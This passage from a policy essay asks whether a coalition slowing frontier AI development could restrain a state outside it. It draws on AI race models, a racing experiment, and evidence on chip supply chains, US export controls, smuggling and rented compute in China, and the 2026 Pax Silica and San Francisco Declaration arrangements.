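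A short American pause would carry little of this risk because the United States could resume before China caught up, but a permanent halt by one side would carry a lot. Scher and colleagues accept that even a halt by both sides would give up the American lead and create some ways for authoritarian rule to arise, though they think the present course is more dangerous.

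## How the absent state reacts when others slow down

The absent state might respond to a partial agreement by slowing down too, which would lower the risk further. It might instead continue at the same pace, or speed up enough to cancel the benefit of the coalition's restraint.

A state that races because it fears a rival might race less once that rival slows down. McBride and Thierer instead expect a state's rivals to exploit its restraint. No binding limit exists to test either view, so the evidence comes from mathematical models, most of them about companies, and from an online experiment.

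### A race for a single prize

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one of the first models of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, developers decide once how much safety to give up for speed, and the advantage of finishing first tempts them to give up more.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the temptation to be hasty. Two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth 100. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, but its win has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves everybody with nothing. A careful developer poses no such risk. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives a developer's average winnings.

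| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty | Rival has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Hasty | 80 | 40 | 80 |

A developer with an active rival does better by hurrying, whatever the rival chooses. Both therefore hurry and get a payoff of 40 each, when they could have had 50. But if the rival stops altogether, hurrying only adds risk, and the remaining developer does better by being careful.

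In a race like this, the absent state would stop hurrying if the coalition halted completely. But a mere slowdown would make the coalition easier to beat, so the absent state would keep hurrying.

This depends on two assumptions. The first is that developers choose only once, so they can't respond to each other. The second is that the prize is the only thing worth having, so a developer with no rival has no reason to rush.

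### Two rivals that can watch and respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop both assumptions. They model two companies that see each other's progress and can change speed at any time. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of all its progress so far. The safety level rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a catastrophe could happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. The danger stays the same or grows as capability gets further ahead of safety.

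Racing means developing at full speed. Pacing means advancing at speed g, level with safety.

Until a catastrophe happens, a company's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a rate β. Suppose α is 2 and β is 1. A company's profit then goes up by about 22% if its own capability rises by 0.1, and drops by about 10% if its rival's does. If both capabilities rise by 0.1, both companies earn about 11% more. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is larger than β, so progress by both makes both richer.

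Because the danger can grow during a race, they summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of catastrophe that would make racing exactly as profitable as it is under the changing danger. They then look for equilibria, which are pairs of plans where neither company could do better by changing only its own plan. Two cutoffs separate the possible outcomes.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
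|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both race, and lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both race, or both pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. Racing adds 1 − g to both companies' speed, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is smaller than that, both prefer to race.

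The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. The leader can't affect the rival's progress, so β doesn't affect the comparison. Slowing to the pace of safety reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α but removes the hazard while the leader stays ahead. Above the cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival keeps racing.

The leading company benefits from slowing down only until a rival catches up and races past the safety level. The danger then returns whatever the old leader does, so it might as well race again. A company in second place gains nothing by slowing down, because its own speed doesn't affect the frontier. If the same holds for countries, the United States might have a selfish reason to slow down for a while without China, but China would have no such reason to slow down alone.

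### Slowing alone in the middle range

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, so both racing and pacing are equilibria.

The leader's capability and the level of safety both start at 0.2, while the rival's capability starts at 0.1. If the leader slows to the pace at which safety improves and the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff depends on what happens next. Each payoff below is the value of all the leader's future profits, discounted for delay and the chance of catastrophe, divided by its initial profit rate. The first two are Fudenberg and Koh's, and the third follows from their formulas.

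| What the companies do | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 |
| Leader slows until the rival catches up, then both race | 0.3396 |
| Leader slows until the rival catches up, then both pace | about 0.370 |

The leader loses about 1.5% if it slows down and the rival never does. It gains about 7% if the rival also slows down once it has caught up. On these numbers, slowing down is worth trying if the leader thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to follow.

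The rival races at first in both cases, because it is behind. During that time, the leader can't tell from the rival's speed whether its own restraint will work. If the United States paused with a lead of about seven months, for example, Chinese developers might work at full speed for all seven months and then slow down, or they might never slow down. American opponents of the pause could cite those months as proof that it had failed, although they would be very weak evidence of that.

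Pacing also becomes impossible if it starts too late. When capability is already far above the safety level, the leader would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it prefers to keep racing, even at the risk of a catastrophe.

### Why a promise to stop for good may fail

Pacing can hold in the middle range because each company expects that if it breaks away, the other will race again. In one version of the model, both companies pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain pacing whenever both companies would rather pace together than race each other.

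A coalition that promised to hold back no matter what the absent state did would give up that threat. As long as the hazard stays below the upper cutoff, racing is a company's best reply to any fixed course its rival takes, including stopping completely.

This result is the opposite of the one in the single-prize race, where a complete halt calms the other side. The models differ because they assume different motives. A state that only wants to win can relax once its rival has stopped, but one that also wants more capable AI for its economy or army still has a reason to build it. Trump has given both reasons, saying that there will be one winner and one loser but also that he will never stifle the technology.

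A conditional limit therefore has a better chance of calming the absent state than an unconditional one. The coalition would slow down, say publicly what it expected in return, and speed up again if the absent state didn't do it. Finke's proposed four-month notice period would make the threat to speed up easier to carry out than MIRI's 12-month period would.

The absent state also has to believe the threat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause when a race at full speed would, at first, have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the follower secretly resumed at the start of the pause, the leader would do better to stay paused than to join the race. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to race doesn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous.

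A coalition that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would find it especially hard to deter a rival by threatening to race too, because nobody would expect it to build something that it thought would kill everyone. It would need a different threat, such as sanctions.

### Transparency and trust

Each side also needs to see what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a simpler race in which two companies advance at the same speed until they stop, and a company that stops cannot restart. The danger comes only from developing new technology, so it ends when both have stopped.

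If each company immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where the extra profit from going further no longer justifies the risk, even for a company whose rival has already stopped. A company that reaches this point can safely stop because it knows its rival will see it stop and do the same.

If each company is very slow to detect that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes a catastrophe certain. Faster detection rules this out, but it tempts each company to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Under certain conditions, they overshoot the stopping point by an amount at most proportional to the average detection delay.

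Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company is unsure whether its rival is rational or is a type that never stops. If the companies have little trust that their rival is rational, they always race to catastrophe. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or never. With high trust, two rational companies have only a small chance of racing forever, and that chance shrinks quickly as trust grows.

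When trust is moderate, better monitoring can lead a company that would have stopped first to wait instead, because waiting for the other side has less of a downside. Stopping first makes sense again only if monitoring becomes faster still. A modest improvement in how well two countries can monitor each other could therefore make both less willing to stop first.

A coalition could show the absent state that it has slowed down, for example by inviting observers into its data centres. This would address one reason for the absent state to keep racing, the suspicion that the others haven't slowed down. But it wouldn't show the coalition what the absent state was doing. A state that refuses to sign anything also gives others some reason to think it would never stop racing, although it might have refused because it doubted them.

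Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their models. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also study companies that develop each model in secret for a fixed time before releasing it. A company that cheats can build a lead during that time, and its rival can respond only when the model is released. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers from their example, their formula gives a longest workable delay of about 0.6 units of time. By then, a company racing in secret would have gained 0.3 in capability on its rival, three times the lead in the example.

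One proposal is for companies to let outside evaluators track their internal models. A leading state that refused to join international limits might still agree to this, because it could allow the evaluators without accepting a cap.

Monitoring also has to catch cheating faster the longer a joint pause lasts, because both sides keep acquiring chips. In Gan's two-country model, a follower that secretly resumes at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the paused leader's level. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. In his main example, the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the pause is worth from about month 19. Halving the cost of inspections delays that point to nearly month 32. An absent state that quietly matched the coalition's restraint would probably admit no inspectors, which would leave the coalition even less time to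 respond.

### What makes companies race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines why companies race and how they react when one of them holds back. It models three laboratories moving from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. When they choose separately, each spends 50%, and the three finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the risk would fall to 6%.

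The difference arises because each laboratory ignores most of the danger its speed creates for the others and wants to beat them to a commercial prize. Gan compares how much another month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts the delay. Under the common rule, a 0.25% reduction is enough, but a racing laboratory requires about 8.3%. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to others, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

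The contest looks dominant partly because of how Gan built the model. He set the contest's strength to reproduce a 50% share taken from a scenario, rather than measuring real companies' motives. The contest's importance also depends on the order in which he removes the two forces. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk, while removing it second eliminates only 39%. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the difference, or 44% if a full-speed race has a 25% chance of catastrophe.

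Gan also has one laboratory cut its share to 0.06%, the level under the common rule. The other two respond by slowing down, from 50% to 35%, and the total risk falls from 75% to 57%. By his formula, the total would have been about 61% if they had kept their speed. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the restrained laboratory, and the others' reaction adds about four percentage points. If the laboratory cuts its share only to 10%, the others slow to 46%, and the total risk falls to 68%.

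In this model, when one laboratory slows down a little, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Their chances of winning improve, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and become more careful. But if each had a one-in-three chance before, speed also becomes more valuable, because their chances are now closer to one in two, where a head start changes the odds most. With three laboratories, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each company is worth without it, and speed up if it is less.

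With only two competitors, the second effect is reversed. Each starts with an even chance, which is when speed matters most. If one slows down, the odds are no longer even, so the other always slows down at least slightly. This is mildly encouraging for a contest between two countries, although each country also has several companies competing with each other.

Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about how safety research affects a race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because the safe speed is closer to full speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.45, both companies race if safety advances at half of full speed, because the hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.5. If safety advances at 80%, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, both below the hazard, and the companies can sustain pacing.

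In Gan's model, no speed is completely safe, and laboratories use some of any gain in safety to go faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. But the laboratories would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to about 66%. A coalition that shared its safety research with the absent state would therefore probably reduce risk, even if that state sped up somewhat.

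### A rival that depends on the leader's progress

The absent state might also slow down without choosing to. In Gan's two-country model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. He assumes the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. These assumptions imply that about 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from learning from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy, so its progress slows.

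If the leader pauses for 12 months at the beginning and does safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, even though the follower keeps racing. If both pause for 12 months, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27%.

This striking result for one-sided restraint depends on Gan's generous assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced stage ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to stop it. Without this assumption, even a joint two-year pause leaves the risk at 79%, because the follower still has to go through the dangerous stage afterwards. The figures for the lead, the catch-up time and the risk of a full-speed race come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements.

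The timing of restraint also matters. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the risk from 75% to 65% when the leader has no rival, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97% when a rival keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, so the follower can catch up and add a second set of equally dangerous systems. A partial agreement might therefore do harm if it delayed most of its restraint until AI was very advanced, even if the absent state never reacted.

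### An experiment with people who fell behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. About 44% of the 338 were from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, they chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. From the sixth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them.

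The winner could still lose everything in a setback, and the chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

The rules made a little unsafe development very attractive. In a nine-round game in the 90% group, if both players always choose safe, they tie and get 59 points each. If one player chooses unsafe once while the other always chooses safe, the first player wins and has a 90% chance of keeping 110.4 points, or about 99 on average.

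The data supported none of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants in the 90% group chose unsafe development about as often as those in the 60% group. Participants' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. This gives some support to the idea that restraint by one side encourages restraint by the other.

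The finding in the paper's title is much weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen safe, each additional step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that didn't separate rounds by the players' previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe.

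If falling behind does make people reckless, it could threaten a partial agreement. The coalition would be losing ground, so its members would feel pressure to drop their limits. An absent state that was ahead or catching up would feel less of that pressure.

The experiment also left out the danger that matters most here, that an AI catastrophe could kill people in every country. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so players had no reason to be cautious for their opponent's sake. The researchers also didn't control what opponents did, so they can't be sure that one player's choice caused the next player's.

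### From companies to governments

In all of these models, both sides agree on how dangerous AI is, but real governments don't. Suppose a coalition thinks the effective hazard is 0.9, but the absent state thinks it is 0.3. With Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, the absent state would race whether or not the coalition held back, though evidence of the danger could change its behaviour.

Restraint might provide some of that evidence, because a government that gives up income and military strength shows that it takes the danger seriously. Williams and Freund think a real pause by Anthropic would have had a similar effect. But the absent state could also conclude that the coalition was weak, or had fallen behind and wanted others to wait.

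Domestic politics makes governments less predictable than the companies in the models. A president can promise to resume development if China races ahead, but the next president might not keep that promise. Fudenberg and Koh find that patient companies are more willing to slow down, because the danger of racing builds up over time. Leaders facing an election may care more about this year's economic growth than about a danger that peaks after they leave office.

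Governments also don't set the speed of development directly. Gan's three laboratories race at full speed even without a foreign rival. If China joined an agreement and the United States did not, American companies would still compete with each other for customers and investors. Chinese restraint might make Washington less afraid, but it would do little to slow those companies unless Washington restrained them.

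A government that cares about its citizens' lives has more reason to hold back than a company that would lose only its future earnings. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies considered the harm to the rest of society as well as their own profits.

Military aims are harder to fit into the models. If a rival's progress threatens a country's security, β is larger than it would be for a company. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 in the example lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the second at 1.0. Two military rivals would then benefit from joint restraint in more situations than two companies, but neither would have more reason to slow down alone. Advanced AI also strengthens a country's own military, which raises α. If α rose to 3 as well, the cutoffs would be 0.75 and 1.5, and the danger would have to be greater before either side held back.

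A government might also fear that its rival's AI could give it a permanent military advantage. Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't capture that fear because its profits are smooth. The race for a single prize describes it better. In that race, the absent state relaxes only if its rival has stopped completely. But a country that halts development keeps its chips and researchers, so the absent state couldn't be sure the halt would last.

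## Whether a coalition can hold back a state outside it

A state outside the coalition that keeps racing to develop AI needs a steady supply of AI chips, and coalition members may make those chips or the machines that produce them. MIRI's plan for such states relies on withholding both. The plan is more likely to work against China than against the United States, which controls far more of the supply.

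### The AI chip supply chain

Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips but don't manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all AI processors, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that it does so in only a couple of plants. Printing the finest circuit patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate that market.

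A chokepoint is a supply-chain stage that very few firms or states control. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all joined a coalition, the chokepoints it held would depend on which leading state stayed out.

| Stage | Main companies | Without China | Without the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other US companies | Held | Not held |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Held | Held |
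| EUV lithography | ASML | Held | Held |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Held | Mostly held |

The rest of the equipment in a chip factory comes from more places. American companies add 41% of the value of chipmaking equipment, and European and Japanese companies add 24% each, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

### If China stays out

China is trying to build its own version of every stage, but its chip companies are far behind. Huawei, the largest of them, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

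The main bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's AI chip output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. A coalition that included South Korea and the United States could therefore greatly reduce China's chip production by restricting memory alone.

The export controls that the United States has applied to China since 2022 are the closest thing to a real test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 paper, quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who called them the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. But their official purpose, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is to restrict chips "critical for military advantage", and they put no limit on American developers. They can therefore test whether a leading state can be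 denied chips, but not whether denial combined with restraint at home would make anyone safer.

### What the export controls restricted

The October 2022 rules covered chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted models but had slower connections. Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) points out.

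In October 2023 the United States restricted those chips too. It replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its area, and extended licensing to 43 countries to make rerouting harder, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The same rules brought American limits on chipmaking equipment closer to Dutch and Japanese ones. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its controls and extended them to more foreign-made products, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

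Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It had only about 15% of the H200's processing power, but its fast memory made it good at running models. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million before Washington required a licence in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, and Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy the chip. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that in December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would approve sales of the H200 itself, the most powerful AI chip it had ever cleared for China. ChinaTalk later reported that regulatory uncertainty was holding up the H200 orders.

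Because of these changes, the controls only show how well intermittent denial works. A coalition that closed each gap immediately might do better. But the United States relaxed its rules several times despite strong reasons to be strict, so a coalition of many governments might find it even harder to be consistent.

### What happened to Chinese computing power

ChinaTalk estimated the total number of chips that Chinese companies could use, wherever the chips were, in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing speed. Its estimates have very wide margins of error.

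| How Chinese companies got the computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

That total is about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures are lower because Epoch AI counts different things. It estimates that China has about 10% of the computing power installed since 2022, and the United States 72%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled and rented chips.

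The controls probably explain much of the gap, but nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI, so they might have bought fewer chips anyway. Counting chips in H100-equivalents also understates China's ability to run models. An H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100, but it is arguably the better chip for running models, according to ChinaTalk.

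There is some direct evidence that the shortage slowed Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei's chips delayed one of DeepSeek's models. Software is part of the problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programs that developers need to use Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for several years, but will accept the extra cost of training on Chinese ones when they have to.

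### Smuggling and rented computers

By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggling and foreign rental provided about half of China's computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains why export controls missed so much of it. The controls rely on someone to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop the same customer from renting it over the internet, but they provide no way to do any of this.

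Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of the computing power inside the country. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000. The largest allegation is in an American indictment, which accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company but explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China.

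Epoch AI made one estimate from chips that went missing outside China and another from sales on the Chinese grey market, where reselling restricted chips is legal. The two estimates overlap, which makes them more credible, but both depend on guesses about what investigators missed. Epoch AI assumes that somewhere between 10% and 80% of diverted chips have been discovered. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public.

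Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Renting chips was easier still, and for years it was apparently legal. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could pay to use one in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's claim that distance makes rented computers poorly suited to large training runs seems doubtful, because chips in a single data centre exchange data at full speed wherever the customer is. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

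### The November 2026 rule

The United States tried to stop this with a rule that WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates to 15 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A seller must identify the data centre's customers and their owners. If the data centre won't provide this information, the law presumes that the seller knew of any violation.

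The threshold is low for a business but fairly high for a capability limit. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s without triggering the new licence, provided that Chinese customers used less than half of the data centre's capacity. In just over two weeks, those chips could perform 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's draft would allow in a training run. The company could also rent computers inside the United States, because the rule doesn't cover them.

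Sellers must also get licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule lists as having a higher risk of diversion, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Companies might challenge the rule in court, because WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously told companies that export rules didn't cover providing computing power, and had supported a bill that would give it authority to regulate this.

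The rule shows that a coalition could restrict rental without first installing monitoring devices in every chip, but it is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. Its success will depend partly on Southeast Asian governments. Malaysia says it won't let anyone use its territory to get around export controls, and Malaysia and Singapore have both investigated suspected diversion.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

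The United States is also organising the countries that hold the chokepoints. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains, with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the United Kingdom. The founding declaration is not binding, according to infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* (2026). XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports that the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June 2026.

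On 15 November, the date WilmerHale gives for the chip rule, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to protect both the technologies and materials that AI supply chains need and the infrastructure those chains run on, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, which also calls for cooperation in enforcing each country's existing protections. Five proposed working groups would cover subjects such as supply chains, security and AI adoption.

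The declaration promotes economic growth led by AI and does not limit what the signatories may build. For a safety coalition, it shows only that many of the necessary countries will cooperate on supply. Neither Taiwan, home of TSMC, nor the Netherlands, home of ASML, was among the ten signatories. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

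China's foreign ministry objected the next day. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI a shared asset of humanity and opposed "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", Tseng reported in The Epoch Times. The declaration doesn't name China, but it refers to "hostile actors". This objection would be weaker against a coalition that offered China membership on the same terms as everyone else. Such a coalition would also have to be willing to sell China chips if China accepted the limits, which the American controls don't provide for.

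### Better methods make up for missing chips

Even a perfect embargo wouldn't stop an outsider from finding ways to train the same model with fewer chips. For example, if training methods became three times as efficient each year and a developer's computing power also grew 3.3-fold, the combined effect would be equivalent to a roughly tenfold annual increase in computing power.

An outsider with one-seventh of the coalition's computing power would then be about ten months behind. If the coalition stopped advancing and the outsider kept getting new chips, it would catch up in about ten months. If the coalition also cut off the outsider's supply of new chips, the outsider would have to rely on better methods alone, and catching up would take about 21 months, roughly twice as long.

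The result changes if methods for matching an existing capability improve sixtyfold a year, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team has suggested they might. The outsider would then catch up in a little over four months with new chips and in under six months without them, so denying it those chips would delay it by only about six weeks.

Both calculations probably underestimate the benefit of denying chips to an outsider, because researchers need chips to test new methods and a shortage would also slow that work. But the calculations help explain why China, with about a seventh of the American computing power, has stayed only about seven months behind. The American controls are supposed to preserve a lead while the United States keeps developing AI. A coalition that had stopped development would have the much harder task of keeping the outsider below a fixed level.

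As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes, chip controls also can't prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, and nobody can recall the copies once they are published.

### If the United States stays out

A coalition without the United States could in theory cut off the American supply of new AI chips. Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC can't finish many of them without Korean memory. Such an embargo would hurt American AI companies more than anything the United States has yet done to Chinese ones, because American companies depend on these few suppliers and have planned enormous purchases.

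But the embargo would leave American developers with the chips they already have. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The coalition could close or restrict their data centres on its own territory, but most of the chips are in the United States. American developers could keep advancing on those chips for some time by improving their methods. If an outsider with little computing power could catch up with a stationary coalition in a couple of years, a country that already leads could stay ahead of it.

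The United States can also interfere at the stages it doesn't own. TSMC's factories use American equipment, and American companies design most of the AI chips TSMC makes. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule already requires manufacturers and packaging companies worldwide to get an American licence before transferring certain advanced chips for designers that Washington hasn't approved. Taiwan depends on American weapons and support against China, so it would be taking an extraordinary risk by joining an embargo on the United States.

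The Netherlands has had a milder version of this argument. A proposed American law, the MATCH Act, would let the United States restrict ASML's sales and servicing of older lithography machines in China. The Dutch government sees the bill as an infringement of its autonomy, and its trade minister travelled to Washington to lobby against it, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). The Netherlands joined Pax Silica during the same visit. Despite resisting American control over ASML's customers, the Dutch haven't come close to refusing to supply American companies.

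Friendly governments have little protection from American controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers and capped the computing power that many of them, including some allies, could import. According to the 2026 paper *Sovereign by necessity?*, they strongly criticised the rule, and the Trump administration withdrew it before its main obligations took effect. The November rule treats several signatories of the San Francisco Declaration similarly. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, and excludes chip designers based in Israel from one of the two ways to avoid the new manufacturing restrictions. A coalition acting against Washington could expect harsher treatment than these partners received.

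China could strengthen such a coalition by joining. SemiAnalysis reports that after China cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets to the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to allow Nvidia sales to China again to get them back. This is the best evidence that outside pressure can change American policy on AI chips. But China won permission to buy more chips, which was a small concession for the United States. Persuading the United States to halt frontier development would take far more pressure, and China would also have to endure American retaliation.

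A coalition without the United States could therefore slow American developers somewhat, at great expense, but probably not for long. A coalition without China would have a much better chance of gaining useful time.

### Self-sufficiency, retaliation and war

A country that can't buy chips has a stronger reason to learn to make them. If denying China chips speeds up its own chip industry, a coalition could gain a year or two now but later lose its main source of leverage.

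The evidence is mixed. IFP, an American think tank, argues that controls on chipmaking equipment are what hold Huawei back, and that Beijing would protect its chip companies whether or not Nvidia could sell in China. IFP reports elsewhere that Chinese regulators banned purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip when it was legally available, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives, which supports the second claim. But Beijing may have learned from years of American restrictions not to rely on American chips, so the ban doesn't prove that China would have rejected the H20 without those restrictions.

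Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory are less likely than restrictions on finished chips to strengthen China's domestic chip industry. Any shortage encourages that industry, but these restrictions also slow it. Epoch AI's forecast suggests that they will keep slowing it until about 2030. A coalition formed in the 2030s might find that China no longer needed the equipment and memory its members controlled.

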